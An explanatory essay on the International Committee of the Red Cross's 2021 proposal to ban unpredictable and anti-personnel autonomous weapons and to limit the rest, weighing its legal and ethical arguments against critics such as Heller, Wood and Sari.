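# The ICRC's 2021 Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems

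## What the ICRC proposed in 2021, and the law it started from

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, asked states to adopt new, legally binding rules on such weapons. The ICRC's position paper (2021) recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also those designed or used to apply force against people. It recommends that states regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, and by requiring that people supervise the weapons and can deactivate them in time.

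The ICRC's proposals are not legally binding. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), the organisation is an association in Swiss law with international legal personality and 15 to 25 members, whom it recruits itself from among Swiss citizens. One of its tasks is to "prepare any development" of international humanitarian law, the body of law that limits how parties fight wars and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. The same words appear in the *Statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (1986), which the Movement's International Conference adopted, and each state party to the Geneva Conventions has a vote in that conference. States, and not only the ICRC itself, have therefore accepted that the ICRC may prepare and propose new law, but they decide whether to adopt it. Peter Maurer, the ICRC's president at the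 time, acknowledged this when he launched the position, saying in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* that it was "for States to decide whether to adopt new rules".

The recommendations still carried some weight. The ICRC had pressed its concerns about chemical weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as states worked towards treaties on each. Experts quoted in Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021) thought the ICRC's stature might finally bring governments to negotiate.

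### Which weapons the definition covers

A person activates or launches an autonomous weapon, and its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals around it. The system checks these readings against a target profile, a generalized set of readings that represents a type of target, such as the radar signature of a class of warship. If the readings match, the weapon strikes. The user knows roughly where the weapon will operate and what sort of object should trigger it, but not which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

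A target profile describes a type of object, not a particular one, and anything that produces matching sensor readings will trigger the weapon. Maurer gave the example of a weapon that starts striking civilian buses over a wide area because its sensor responds to them, as they are shaped like soldiers' transport vehicles. In *Target profiles* (2020), the campaign group Article 36 proposed basing the legal definition on this concept because these weapons vary widely in physical form but all use the same process.

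The ICRC's own test, whether a person chooses the specific target, is simpler to apply. A close-in gun that defends a warship against missiles is autonomous because the crew switch it on and an approaching missile then triggers it to fire. It is still autonomous if an officer watches it and can stop it, since cancelling a strike is different from choosing its target. In a mode where the crew must authorise each engagement, the same gun falls outside the definition. A mine is also autonomous, and its target profile may be just a certain weight on a pressure plate. In 2021 the ICRC noted only that others had described mines as crude autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), in which the ICRC sets out the legal reasoning at greater length, counts them as such without reservation.

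A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous as long as its operator picks the target and triggers the strike, even if the aircraft navigates by itself. A missile that locks on to a ship an officer has already selected is not autonomous either. But if the crew fire a missile into a stretch of sea and leave its sensors to find a ship there, the missile selects the target and so falls within the definition. The same model of missile might allow both uses.

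The definition also excludes software that suggests targets to a commander, which the ICRC deals with in separate papers. It does cover such software when the output fires a weapon directly, and the 2021 paper mentions networks in which targeting software may trigger separate weapons. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as when a person approves the software's suggestions with barely a glance. The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed treaty language relevant to these cases, under which "human intervention" would exclude human inputs that "do not materially affect" the selection or engagement of targets. Under that wording, a weapon would still count as autonomous if a person's approval were purely formal, but the ICRC did not say how to judge when approval is purely formal.

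The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence, though the ICRC has not always taken this approach. In a report of October 2011, it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could learn or adapt to changing circumstances, and found that nobody had yet turned such systems into weapons. It classed sentry guns and munitions that detect tanks by sensor as "automated". By the time of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to an experts' meeting, "autonomous" meant able to select and attack targets independently. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) explains that a broad definition allowed people to examine weapons already in service and ask what made them acceptable, and that many experts saw no clear technical line between "highly automated" and "autonomous". The broader class included ship defences that the ICRC did not want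 to ban, as well as the machines that worried it most. A single ban on the whole class therefore no longer made sense, and the debate turned to where to draw lines within it.

### The rules of war behind the argument

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and many also bind states as customary law. Under the principle of distinction, parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a military radar meets this definition by its nature. A hotel can meet it while troops sleep there and stop meeting it when they leave.

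Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the rule of precautions in attack, planners and commanders must take all feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. People who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture) are protected from attack. A weapon is indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful however carefully someone uses it, if users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

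Two further provisions connect these rules to new technology. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Martens clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. The ICRC relies on the clause to include ethical objections in a legal argument.

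The ICRC insisted in 2021 that the users of an autonomous weapon must fulfil all these duties, "not … the weapon itself". Its 2011 report had said that a truly autonomous system would need artificial intelligence capable of implementing humanitarian law, and that this might well prove impossible to program. That objection weakens as engineers make progress, but the later one does not depend on how capable the machine is, because it concerns what the commander can know. Someone has to judge whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon that person must do so at activation, before anyone knows what the weapon will hit. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC therefore concludes that users must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across its whole area and period of operation, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. An officer can plausibly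 do this for a gun that reacts only to incoming missiles over an empty sea, but it is much harder on a road where the army has requisitioned some of the civilian trucks and may return them that afternoon.

Proponents of these weapons often answer that machines could comply with the law better than human soldiers do. The ICRC replied in 2021 that humans use the weapon in either case, so the proper comparison is between people who strike targets they have chosen and people who use a weapon against targets they have not specifically chosen. That framing seems right, but it does not establish which group would comply better. The ICRC also asserted, without offering measurements, that autonomous weapons weaken precision because the user knows less about the eventual target. Ten years earlier, however, its president, Jakob Kellenberger, had allowed that robots might in certain cases cause fewer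 civilian casualties than conventional weapons, in a speech printed in Kellenberger and Spoerri's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (2012).

### From first concern to a call for binding rules

Kellenberger gave that speech in September 2011, the year the ICRC first raised autonomous weapons in public. States took up the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols and whose parties decide by consensus. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss it formally. The ICRC also held its own expert meetings, including one in March 2014 with 21 states and 13 independent experts.

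From 2015 the ICRC called on states to agree on international limits, without saying what legal form these should take. Its 2016 paper describes three possible approaches: better national reviews of new weapons, a definition of the problematic systems, or an agreed account of the human control that law and ethics require. The ICRC favoured the last, alongside stronger national reviews, and did not ask for a treaty.

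Over the next four years the ICRC developed its position. Its ethics report of April 2018 found that the loss of human agency, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity could have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps" ruling out autonomous weapons directed at people. Its technical report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), concludes with doubts that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". In November 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles, which recorded points of agreement and created no new obligations. One of them is that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons.

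In June 2020, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a joint report on what human control means in practice. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, summarised it in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. Militaries can control the weapon's parameters, such as its targets, running time and area of operation. They can also control the environment, for example by keeping civilians out of it, and have people supervise the weapon and intervene when needed. Nearly all of these controls reappear in the third recommendation of 2021.

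Much of the substance was therefore already in print by the end of 2020. Until May 2021, however, the ICRC had left open whether limits should take the form of binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. It now said it was convinced that they should be binding. It also dropped the "perhaps" from its position on weapons that target people. The ICRC wanted binding law because existing rules did not resolve every question these weapons raised, new rules would bring certainty and stability, and without them military practice might weaken protections people already had. Article 36 called the position a significant development, both for its clear finding that new law was needed and for the structure of rules it proposed. The ICRC also thought a political declaration, technical standards or national moratoria could accompany a treaty and help advance it.

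### How armed forces used these weapons in 2021

The ICRC based much of its case for regulation on how armed forces were already using autonomous weapons. It said in 2021 that they used them mostly against military objects such as projectiles, aircraft, warships, radars and tanks. Most of the weapons ran in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many were fixed in place. Users generally activated them where there were no civilians, or kept civilians away with barriers and exclusion zones. A human operator supervised almost all of them in real time and could intervene. Apart from anti-personnel mines, the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people.

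This account of military practice helped the proposal, because limits that careful militaries already observe are hard to dismiss as unworkable. But it was imprecise, with qualifiers such as "generally" and "the majority" and no supporting figures, and it relied on what the ICRC knew about a secretive field. It did not fit mines at all, which, as the ICRC later acknowledged, armed forces had used with far less restraint and with unacceptable consequences for civilians. That history suggests that good practice guarantees little without a rule.

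The ICRC did not expect the restraint to last. Sentry guns at certain borders and military bases already identified human targets. As far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise the shot, but manufacturers were offering versions without that step. Many remotely controlled systems would need only a software upgrade or a new doctrine to remove it. The ICRC feared weapons that relied more on machine learning, covered wider areas for longer, struck people and a greater variety of objects, and operated in towns, all without effective supervision. The military advantages it listed encourage these developments: faster targeting, closing off an area without soldiers, more weapons per operator, and attacks that continue when the enemy jams communications. Attacking despite jamming is especially hard to reconcile with live supervision, since an operator who has lost the radio link can no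 longer call the weapon off.

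## Banning unpredictable weapons and limiting the rest

An operator who cannot call a weapon off must get the legal judgement right beforehand. The ban on unpredictable weapons and the limits on permitted ones are both based on the assumption that users must judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon. The ban would remove weapons for which nobody could make that judgement, and the limits would reduce the number of possible outcomes users must judge for the rest.

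### When an attack begins

Distinction, proportionality and most precautions apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Each strike by an autonomous weapon is such an act, so each has to comply. However, the Protocol does not specify when an attack starts, and some of these weapons search for hours before they find anything. According to a SIPRI report by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), an attack might begin when someone programs the targeting parameters or activates the weapon, or when the weapon starts searching or singles out an object.

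In a legal paper first published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, the ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as an attack that begins when a human activates the system, mainly because people can make the legal assessments only before then. It also points to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from when someone lays the mine. If the attack began only when the weapon selected a target, such as a truck, the rules would start to apply when the commander might no longer be able to intervene.

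The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. The United States told the CCW's expert group in 2019 that merely activating a weapon system might not be an attack. Boulanin and colleagues add that the comparison with mines may not hold for a weapon that is activated far away and starts searching only when it arrives.

Sari (2026) raises a different objection in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit. A user may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Verification therefore includes confirming what that object is, which is impossible until the weapon has found it, so users cannot complete the duty when they activate the weapon. They also cannot complete the proportionality assessment then, because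 it requires a verified military target.

Sari's reading fits the Protocol's wording on verifying "the objectives to be attacked". But it still requires prediction, because if the machine carries out the last step of verification, the person who activates it has to know how reliably it will do so. Boulanin and colleagues similarly found that some states think software could make these assessments and others insist on human judgement, but both groups expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects.

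The word "every" causes more difficulty because, taken literally, it would rule out any weapon that sometimes makes mistakes. The ICRC softens it by asking users to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". This is closer to existing law, which, as Sari points out, requires users to do everything feasible to verify but does not require them to guarantee the result.

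### The argument for the ban

Customary law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC argues that users can direct a weapon or limit its effects only if they can reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike. Some autonomous weapons make this impossible because their software is opaque or changes during use. These weapons are therefore indiscriminate, and a treaty would clarify which ones existing law prohibits.

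The rule on indiscriminate weapons does not obviously support the requirement that people be able to explain the weapon. A user might predict a weapon's behaviour very well from test results and still be unable to explain any single strike. In 2021 the ICRC justified the requirement by accountability, because investigators need to know why a weapon struck a particular person or object before they can hold anyone responsible. This aim is reasonable but seems to go beyond the existing prohibition.

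The single test in the 2021 wording is whether people can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects. The ICRC's March 2024 submission split this into two requirements. First, the user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances of use, and in particular what will trigger it. Second, the user must be able to predict and limit its effects in those circumstances. A weapon that fails either requirement would fall under the ban, which would cover development, production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use.

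A weapon can meet one requirement and fail the other. A munition that fires at any hot engine is easy to explain, but its users cannot limit its effects if they release it over a district without knowing what traffic is there. An opaque image-recognition system that targets ships in a closed stretch of sea containing only enemy warships poses little danger to civilians, but may still fail the requirement about functioning. The 2024 wording could therefore ban some weapons that a careful commander could use lawfully. One argument for the wording is that a state that stockpiles such a weapon may later use it where civilians are present.

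### What "unpredictable" covers

The ICRC accepts that some unpredictability is inherent in all autonomous weapons, because users do not choose the specific target, and addresses it through limits on use. Opacity is a different problem, which arises when people cannot trace how the software gets from a sensor reading to a strike. A weapon changes during use if its targeting criteria at the time of a strike differ from those the user knew at launch. A system can be opaque without ever changing, or change according to a simple, known formula. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes autonomous weapons in general as black boxes and adds that AI-driven ones can adapt in ways their designers did not anticipate, but neither description fits a mine with a pressure plate.

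A fixed image classifier is a program that engineers train on many pictures of tanks and other objects, then freeze before deployment. Testers can measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank in daylight, at dusk or in snow. But its target profile is spread across many numerical weights, so nobody can write it down as they could a radar frequency. The measured error rates hold only as far as the battlefield resembles the tests, and the enemy will use camouflage and decoys to make it differ.

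Whether the classifier would be banned depends on what "explain" means. If users need only state what it responds to and how often it errs under given conditions, a well-tested classifier could be allowed. If they must know why it classified a particular shape as a tank, most classifiers would probably be banned. The ICRC says users must understand both "the definition of its target profile", which a classifier does not have in readable form, and the risk of error, which tests can measure.

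The clearest case for the ban is a system that learns after launch, because by the time it strikes, it is no longer the weapon that lawyers reviewed and the user understood. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again if its functioning changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. Nobody can do that during a mission. The 2021 text covers only changes that affect the use of force, so a drone that merely learns to fly better in a crosswind should not fall under the ban.

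The weapons in a swarm coordinate with one another, and the group may behave in ways its designers did not plan, even if they know every rule each drone follows. The ICRC argues that commanders could then predict the swarm's performance only as a probability distribution, and finds it "difficult to accept" that they could reasonably anticipate its effects. But artillery crews also rely on probability distributions. The range of the swarm's possible results matters more, as does whether trials with the full number of drones support the estimate. A few drones that divide incoming missiles among themselves over open water might be predictable enough to allow, while hundreds that hunt vehicles in a city would be very hard to justify.

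### How much prediction is enough

The ICRC gives no number or test method for "sufficiently" or for "a reasonable degree of certainty". This is not unusual in the law of targeting. Sari reports that Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where there is "substantial doubt", that Norway requires it to be more likely than not a lawful target, and that France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. He thinks the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the risk posed by misidentification.

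A flexible standard like this suits an officer deciding on one attack. It is harder to apply to a ban on building and stockpiling weapons, because a stockpiled weapon has no mission yet. The 2024 reference to "normal or expected circumstances of use" helps, since reviewers can test a weapon against its intended role. But a government that wants to keep a weapon could define that role narrowly enough for the weapon to pass.

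How much the ban covers also depends on how it treats machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. In 2021 the ICRC said that machine learning made a weapon's functioning extremely difficult to understand and predict. In October 2025 it concluded that "such machine learning-based" weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. That conclusion follows a discussion of complex swarms and weapons that change after launch, so "such" may refer only to those. However, the recommendations at the end of the 2026 version list weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely to have unpredictable effects, without limiting this to those types. On this broader reading, most weapons that use AI to recognise targets would be presumed illegal, including those that attack only tanks.

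The executive summary that the ICRC added in 2026 is narrower and gives the example of machine learning that allows a weapon's functioning to change after activation. The argument supports this version better. A classifier that doesn't change after activation may also be too unreliable to use lawfully, but reviewers would have to establish that for the particular weapon, not infer it from the use of machine learning.

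Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, objects to judging these weapons as a category. He argues that distinction primarily regulates how people use weapons, so the question is whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. Less predictable systems would have fewer lawful uses. An element of chance also does not make a weapon wholly unpredictable, since people can narrow its behaviour through its design, its engagement parameters and the choice of munition.

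Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may also strike heavy construction vehicles. Using it near such vehicles might be unlawful, but he thinks it could be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The ICRC takes the opposite view of a very similar case, saying that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

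Wood's objection does not entirely defeat the ban. The law prohibits indiscriminate weapons as well as indiscriminate attacks, and a weapon that rewrites its own targeting criteria is a plausible example. He has a stronger case against banning every opaque weapon. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) says that systems based on machine learning can be very unreliable, but that autonomous weapons can be made highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours.

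There is still good reason to hold opaque software to a higher standard in a weapon than elsewhere. As *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out, a person who oversees an opaque identification system may be able to catch its mistakes. In an autonomous weapon, a mistake by the same system can lead directly to a strike. This justifies stricter testing, but it does not show that testing could never be enough.

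### The limits on permitted weapons

**Type of target.** Restricting targets to military objectives by nature makes a weapon less likely to strike something that is not a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army briefly requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only during that use. A weapon launched while the soldiers are on board may detect the vehicle after they have left, when its shape, heat and engine noise are unchanged. The ICRC also warns that a weapon meant for soldiers' utility trucks could strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A tank is much less likely to lose its military character, and fewer civilian objects resemble it.

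The restriction has a military drawback. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for logistics, medical evacuation and rapid assaults. Autonomous weapons could not target these vehicles, even one carrying troops into an assault. Soldiers could still attack it with a weapon whose target they choose themselves.

Limits on duration and area keep the user's advance assessment from going out of date. A commander who has watched a road all morning may know roughly what will be on it for the next twenty minutes, but not for the next week. Boulanin and colleagues describe a common assumption that the assessment must be made closer to the time of the strike when the surroundings are less predictable or civilians are more likely to be present. The ICRC proposes no maximum in hours or kilometres.

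Limiting the **number of strikes** mainly helps users judge proportionality. The ICRC allows users to assess the military advantage of several strikes together if they form one finite attack, for example when loitering munitions hit radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike must be justified by its own military advantage. Destroying a twentieth truck may bring much less advantage than destroying the first, and anyone who activates a weapon capable of many strikes has to judge all of them in advance.

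The ICRC suggests limiting autonomous weapons to places without civilians, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes or a fenced military compound. This limit protects distinction, because civilian cars may trigger the weapon by mistake, and proportionality, because civilians may be standing near a genuine target.

Requirements for human supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon help users meet their duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Some states object that a duty of active supervision could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. Boulanin and colleagues report doubts about how much a human supervisor adds when fighting happens at machine speed.

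Since 2024 the ICRC has asked for supervision and the ability to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible". If users cannot intervene, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralize itself, and it must have a back-up, such as a battery that runs out, to disable it once it no longer serves its military purpose. These measures prevent the weapon from remaining dangerous indefinitely, but they do not protect civilians on a bus that enters the area ten minutes after launch. The ICRC adds that the duty of precaution may require a commander to choose a different weapon if a feasible alternative would let someone intervene and so reduce civilian harm.

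The ICRC's wording became firmer after 2021, though not in every respect:

| Limit | ICRC, 2021 | ICRC, 2024 | ICRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limits "such as" military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature | Same as 2024 |
| Duration and area | Limits on both | Limits on both | Limits on both |
| Strikes | Limit on scale of use | Limit on number of engagements | Limit on scale, including number of engagements |
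| Civilians | Limits "such as" use only where none are present | Avoid concentrations of civilians | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Supervision | Effective supervision and timely deactivation | As far as feasible; self-destruction or self-neutralization if intervention is impossible | Same as 2024 |

The 2021 position introduced the restriction to military objectives by nature with "such as", which left states free to choose other limits on targets. By 2024 the restriction had become a fixed requirement. The rule on civilians was looser in 2024 and strict again in 2026. Read literally, the latest version would confine autonomous weapons largely to the sea, the air and cleared or uninhabited land, because civilian objects include ordinary houses and cars.

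### An invented example with trucks

Suppose tests show that a hypothetical weapon strikes 95% of the military trucks it meets and 2% of the civilian trucks. On a road with 10 military and 500 civilian trucks, it would strike on average 9.5 military trucks (0.95 × 10) and 10 civilian ones (0.02 × 500), so about 51% of its strikes would hit civilian trucks. With the same 10 military trucks but only 5 civilian ones, it would strike on average 0.1 civilian trucks, and the civilian share would be about 1%.

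The user can predict the average result equally well in both places, so a ban on unpredictable weapons might not prevent the first attack, but keeping civilians out of the area would prevent it. To keep the civilian share below 10%, the user would need to be confident that the weapon would meet no more than 52 civilian trucks for every 10 military ones.

The civilian share of the trucks struck also depends on how long the weapon operates. If the military trucks leave after the first day and another 500 civilian trucks pass on the second, the weapon would strike about 10 more trucks, all of them civilian, raising the civilian share over the two days to about 68%.

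A cap on strikes limits the total harm but not the share of strikes that hit civilian trucks. If the trucks on the busy road arrive in random order, a cap of four strikes would reduce the expected number of civilian trucks hit from ten to about two, but roughly half the strikes would still hit civilian trucks. A more distinctive type of target could reduce that share. If the weapon were instead used against 10 tanks, still struck 95% of them, and mistook only 0.1% of the 500 civilian trucks for tanks, about 5% of its strikes would hit civilian trucks.

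## Banning autonomous weapons that target people

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", both on ethical grounds and because people are much less predictable targets than tanks. A tank makes a better target for an autonomous weapon than a truck does because it is distinctive and stays a military objective. A soldier who is a lawful target, however, can become protected a moment later by surrendering or collapsing from a wound.

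### What the ban would cover

In its 2024 submission, the ICRC proposed treaty language for this recommendation. The ban would apply to any autonomous weapon meant to be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and to any whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person. Like the ban on unpredictable weapons, it would cover every stage from development to use.

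The words about presence, proximity and contact echo the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and would cover a sentry gun that fires at anything with the heat and movement of a human body. The phrase "otherwise represents" seems meant for weapons that identify people by indirect signs, such as a uniform or the signal from a soldier's radio. Because the ban covers weapons "designed or used" to target people, an army could not avoid it by loading a human target profile into a drone built to attack vehicles.

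The ICRC's wording also applies whether or not a weapon kills. Article 36's 2019 policy note *Targeting people* criticised a German army paper for proposing to ban only "lethal" anti-personnel systems, which would leave out weapons that injure without killing and weapons with several purposes. The ICRC's text would cover both if people trigger them. It is less clear whether the text would cover a weapon that detects motorcycles, since the sensors would pick up the machine and the rider together.

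### The legal argument

The ICRC's legal case has four steps:

1. Whether an attacker may lawfully strike a person often depends on what that person is doing, and sometimes on why.
2. These facts can change within seconds, after the user has activated the weapon.
3. A target profile that engineers fix in advance cannot capture all the behaviour and context that matter.
4. Any realistic use of autonomous weapons against people therefore carries a significant risk of violations.

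Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the motive is to sell them for personal gain, but if the aim is to help the enemy, soldiers may attack the thief for as long as the participation lasts. A camera would record the same act in both cases. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian.

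Soldiers are lawful targets even when they are not fighting, unless they are hors de combat. But a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands may look, to a sensor, much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. States disagree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical help. A rifleman who sees any of this can hold fire, but the user of an autonomous weapon made the last decision when activating it, without knowing who would appear in front of the sensor.

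The ICRC also invokes the prohibition on denying quarter, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. Using weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender or a helpless enemy may violate this rule, depending on the circumstances. The risk is greatest with swarms or other large-scale use, because a commander could then expect many strikes on soldiers who were already hors de combat when the weapons selected them. A single mistaken strike would not normally show that the attacker intended to leave no survivors, but sending hundreds of drones that the commander knows will attack the wounded comes much closer to showing that intent.

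### An isolated position

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat situations in which using these weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. This does not imply that every use would be unlawful.

Suppose twenty uniformed soldiers hold a bunker on an uninhabited ridge, and their enemy has watched it for weeks without seeing a civilian. The enemy commander sends drones that will attack any human figure within 200 metres of the bunker for the next five minutes. The problem of identifying civilians, including those who take part in hostilities, largely disappears. The first strike would probably be lawful, but after it some of the soldiers may be wounded, others may try to surrender, and a medic may be treating casualties. The risk of attacking someone the law protects therefore rises with each strike, which makes sending one drone easier to justify than sending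 twenty.

The commander could instead shell the ridge, and the shells might also hit wounded men. But the gunners would be aiming at the position, whereas a drone might target a wounded man individually. Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. The legality of the drone attack may therefore depend largely on whether the commander could have used a weapon that let someone check the target first.

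This example suggests that some uses are lawful. The ICRC does not think this undermines the case for a ban, because states have weighed the military usefulness of other weapons against their risks and made treaties against them, even when the general rules of war did not forbid every use.

Article 36 raises another problem with relying on empty areas. Once an army has declared a zone clear, it may expect anyone found there to show that they are not a target, which a shepherd who wandered onto the ridge could not do. But the law requires the attacker to verify that the person is a target.

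### The ethical argument

In 2021 the ICRC also made an ethical objection, based on human agency, moral responsibility and human dignity, that would remain even if the weapons never struck a protected person. No weapon or software, however sophisticated, can deliberate about whether to kill or be responsible for the decision, as people can. The ICRC argues that if a person is killed without anyone deliberating about it, which it calls "death by algorithm", nobody has made a morally responsible decision about the death or recognised the person's dignity.

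Deliberation also allows restraint. A sniper who may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier washing in a stream can still choose not to, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match the target profile.

It is not obvious that people stop making the decision to kill. The ICRC wrote in 2021 that these weapons in effect substitute machine processes for human decisions about life and death, but it wrote in a legal paper of October 2025 that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The two statements are compatible if the first means that no human decides to kill the particular person who dies. This seems to be the best version of the argument, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the weapon is.

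### Crewed tanks and warships

The ban would still allow a missile that searches an area of sea for enemy warships, even though a hit might kill a hundred sailors. The missile's user doesn't know who the sailors are, and nobody deliberates about them individually, so the argument from agency and responsibility applies to them too.

Dignity is a better reason for treating the two cases differently. The missile's target profile describes a ship, while an anti-personnel drone's profile describes a human being, so only the drone reduces a person to a set of sensor readings. But this distinction is narrow, because people predictably die in both cases. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), gives the example of a Brimstone missile that seeks out a tank by its radar signature. He thinks the soldiers it kills are treated as objects just as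 much as the victims of an autonomous weapon are.

Surrender is also a problem when the target is a crewed object. According to an ICRC commentary that Heller quotes, a ship's crew should surrender by ceasing fire and lowering the flag, but a missile that identifies ships by hull shape would not detect this. The legal difference between people and crewed objects is therefore one of degree. A ship's crew surrenders as a group, while each of a hundred infantrymen may surrender or be wounded at a different time.

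The ICRC partly acknowledges the difficulty. It says its ethical concerns apply to all autonomous weapons that endanger people but are "most acute" for those that target people directly. It also cites its joint report with SIPRI, according to which inhabited targets such as military aircraft, vehicles and buildings could raise similar concerns. But none of its recommendations rules out crewed targets. Most of its limits on permitted weapons protect civilians, so the sailors' main protection is a supervisor who might call off the strike.

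The ethical argument therefore supports a wider ban than the ICRC proposes. Extending the ban to crewed targets would outlaw some long-established weapons, such as Heller's example of the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the 1960s and can seek out any submarine within range. The ICRC's narrower ban is easier to defend as a practical choice, because it applies where the objection is strongest and where armed forces would give up the least.

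### Human soldiers and machines

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks the ethical argument condemns too much of ordinary warfare. Soldiers use barrage fire to cover an area without aiming at anyone in particular, and bomber crews at 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals they kill. One partial answer, found in the ICRC's earlier work on ethics, is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, place or time. Gunners firing a barrage at least choose the place and time. That gives them more control over the attack, but it is hard to see how it shows more respect for the people they hit.

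Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts as intended. He cites decades of psychological research showing that people often fail at each of these, particularly in danger. In his view, autonomous weapons need only comply with the law as well as real soldiers do. He expects them eventually to do better, and argues that the duty to spare civilians would then require states to use them.

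He also thinks the law depends less on inferring people's intentions than critics suppose. A uniform makes a soldier a lawful target, and identifying a uniform is a task for object recognition. Surrender depends on outward conduct, such as raised hands, not on what the soldier intends. A machine also has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could wait longer before firing.

This is a good reply to the claim that machines must understand intentions, but it doesn't resolve the ICRC's examples. An unconscious soldier gives no signal. On the thief at the military base, Heller points out that under the ICRC's own guidance, direct participation depends on the objective purpose of an act, not the person's state of mind. But a sensor that detects someone carrying rifles through a gate will rarely provide evidence of that purpose.

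Heller accepts that some cases require human understanding. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller agrees that a human would be better than an autonomous weapon at recognising that the children are playing if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that explains the situation.

His evidence about machine recognition is less persuasive. One system sorted photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with about 95% accuracy, and another recognised certain types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. Neither result shows how well a drone would recognise a wounded man through smoke. A system that wrongly identified 5% of unarmed people as armed would also misidentify about 50 people in an unarmed crowd of 1,000.

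Better recognition would nevertheless weaken the ICRC's legal argument. If realistic trials showed that a drone reliably spared people who had surrendered or were wounded, its user could take this into account when activating it, and sudden changes in a person's status would matter less. The ICRC's claim that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender is partly a prediction about technology, and its ethical argument doesn't depend on that prediction.

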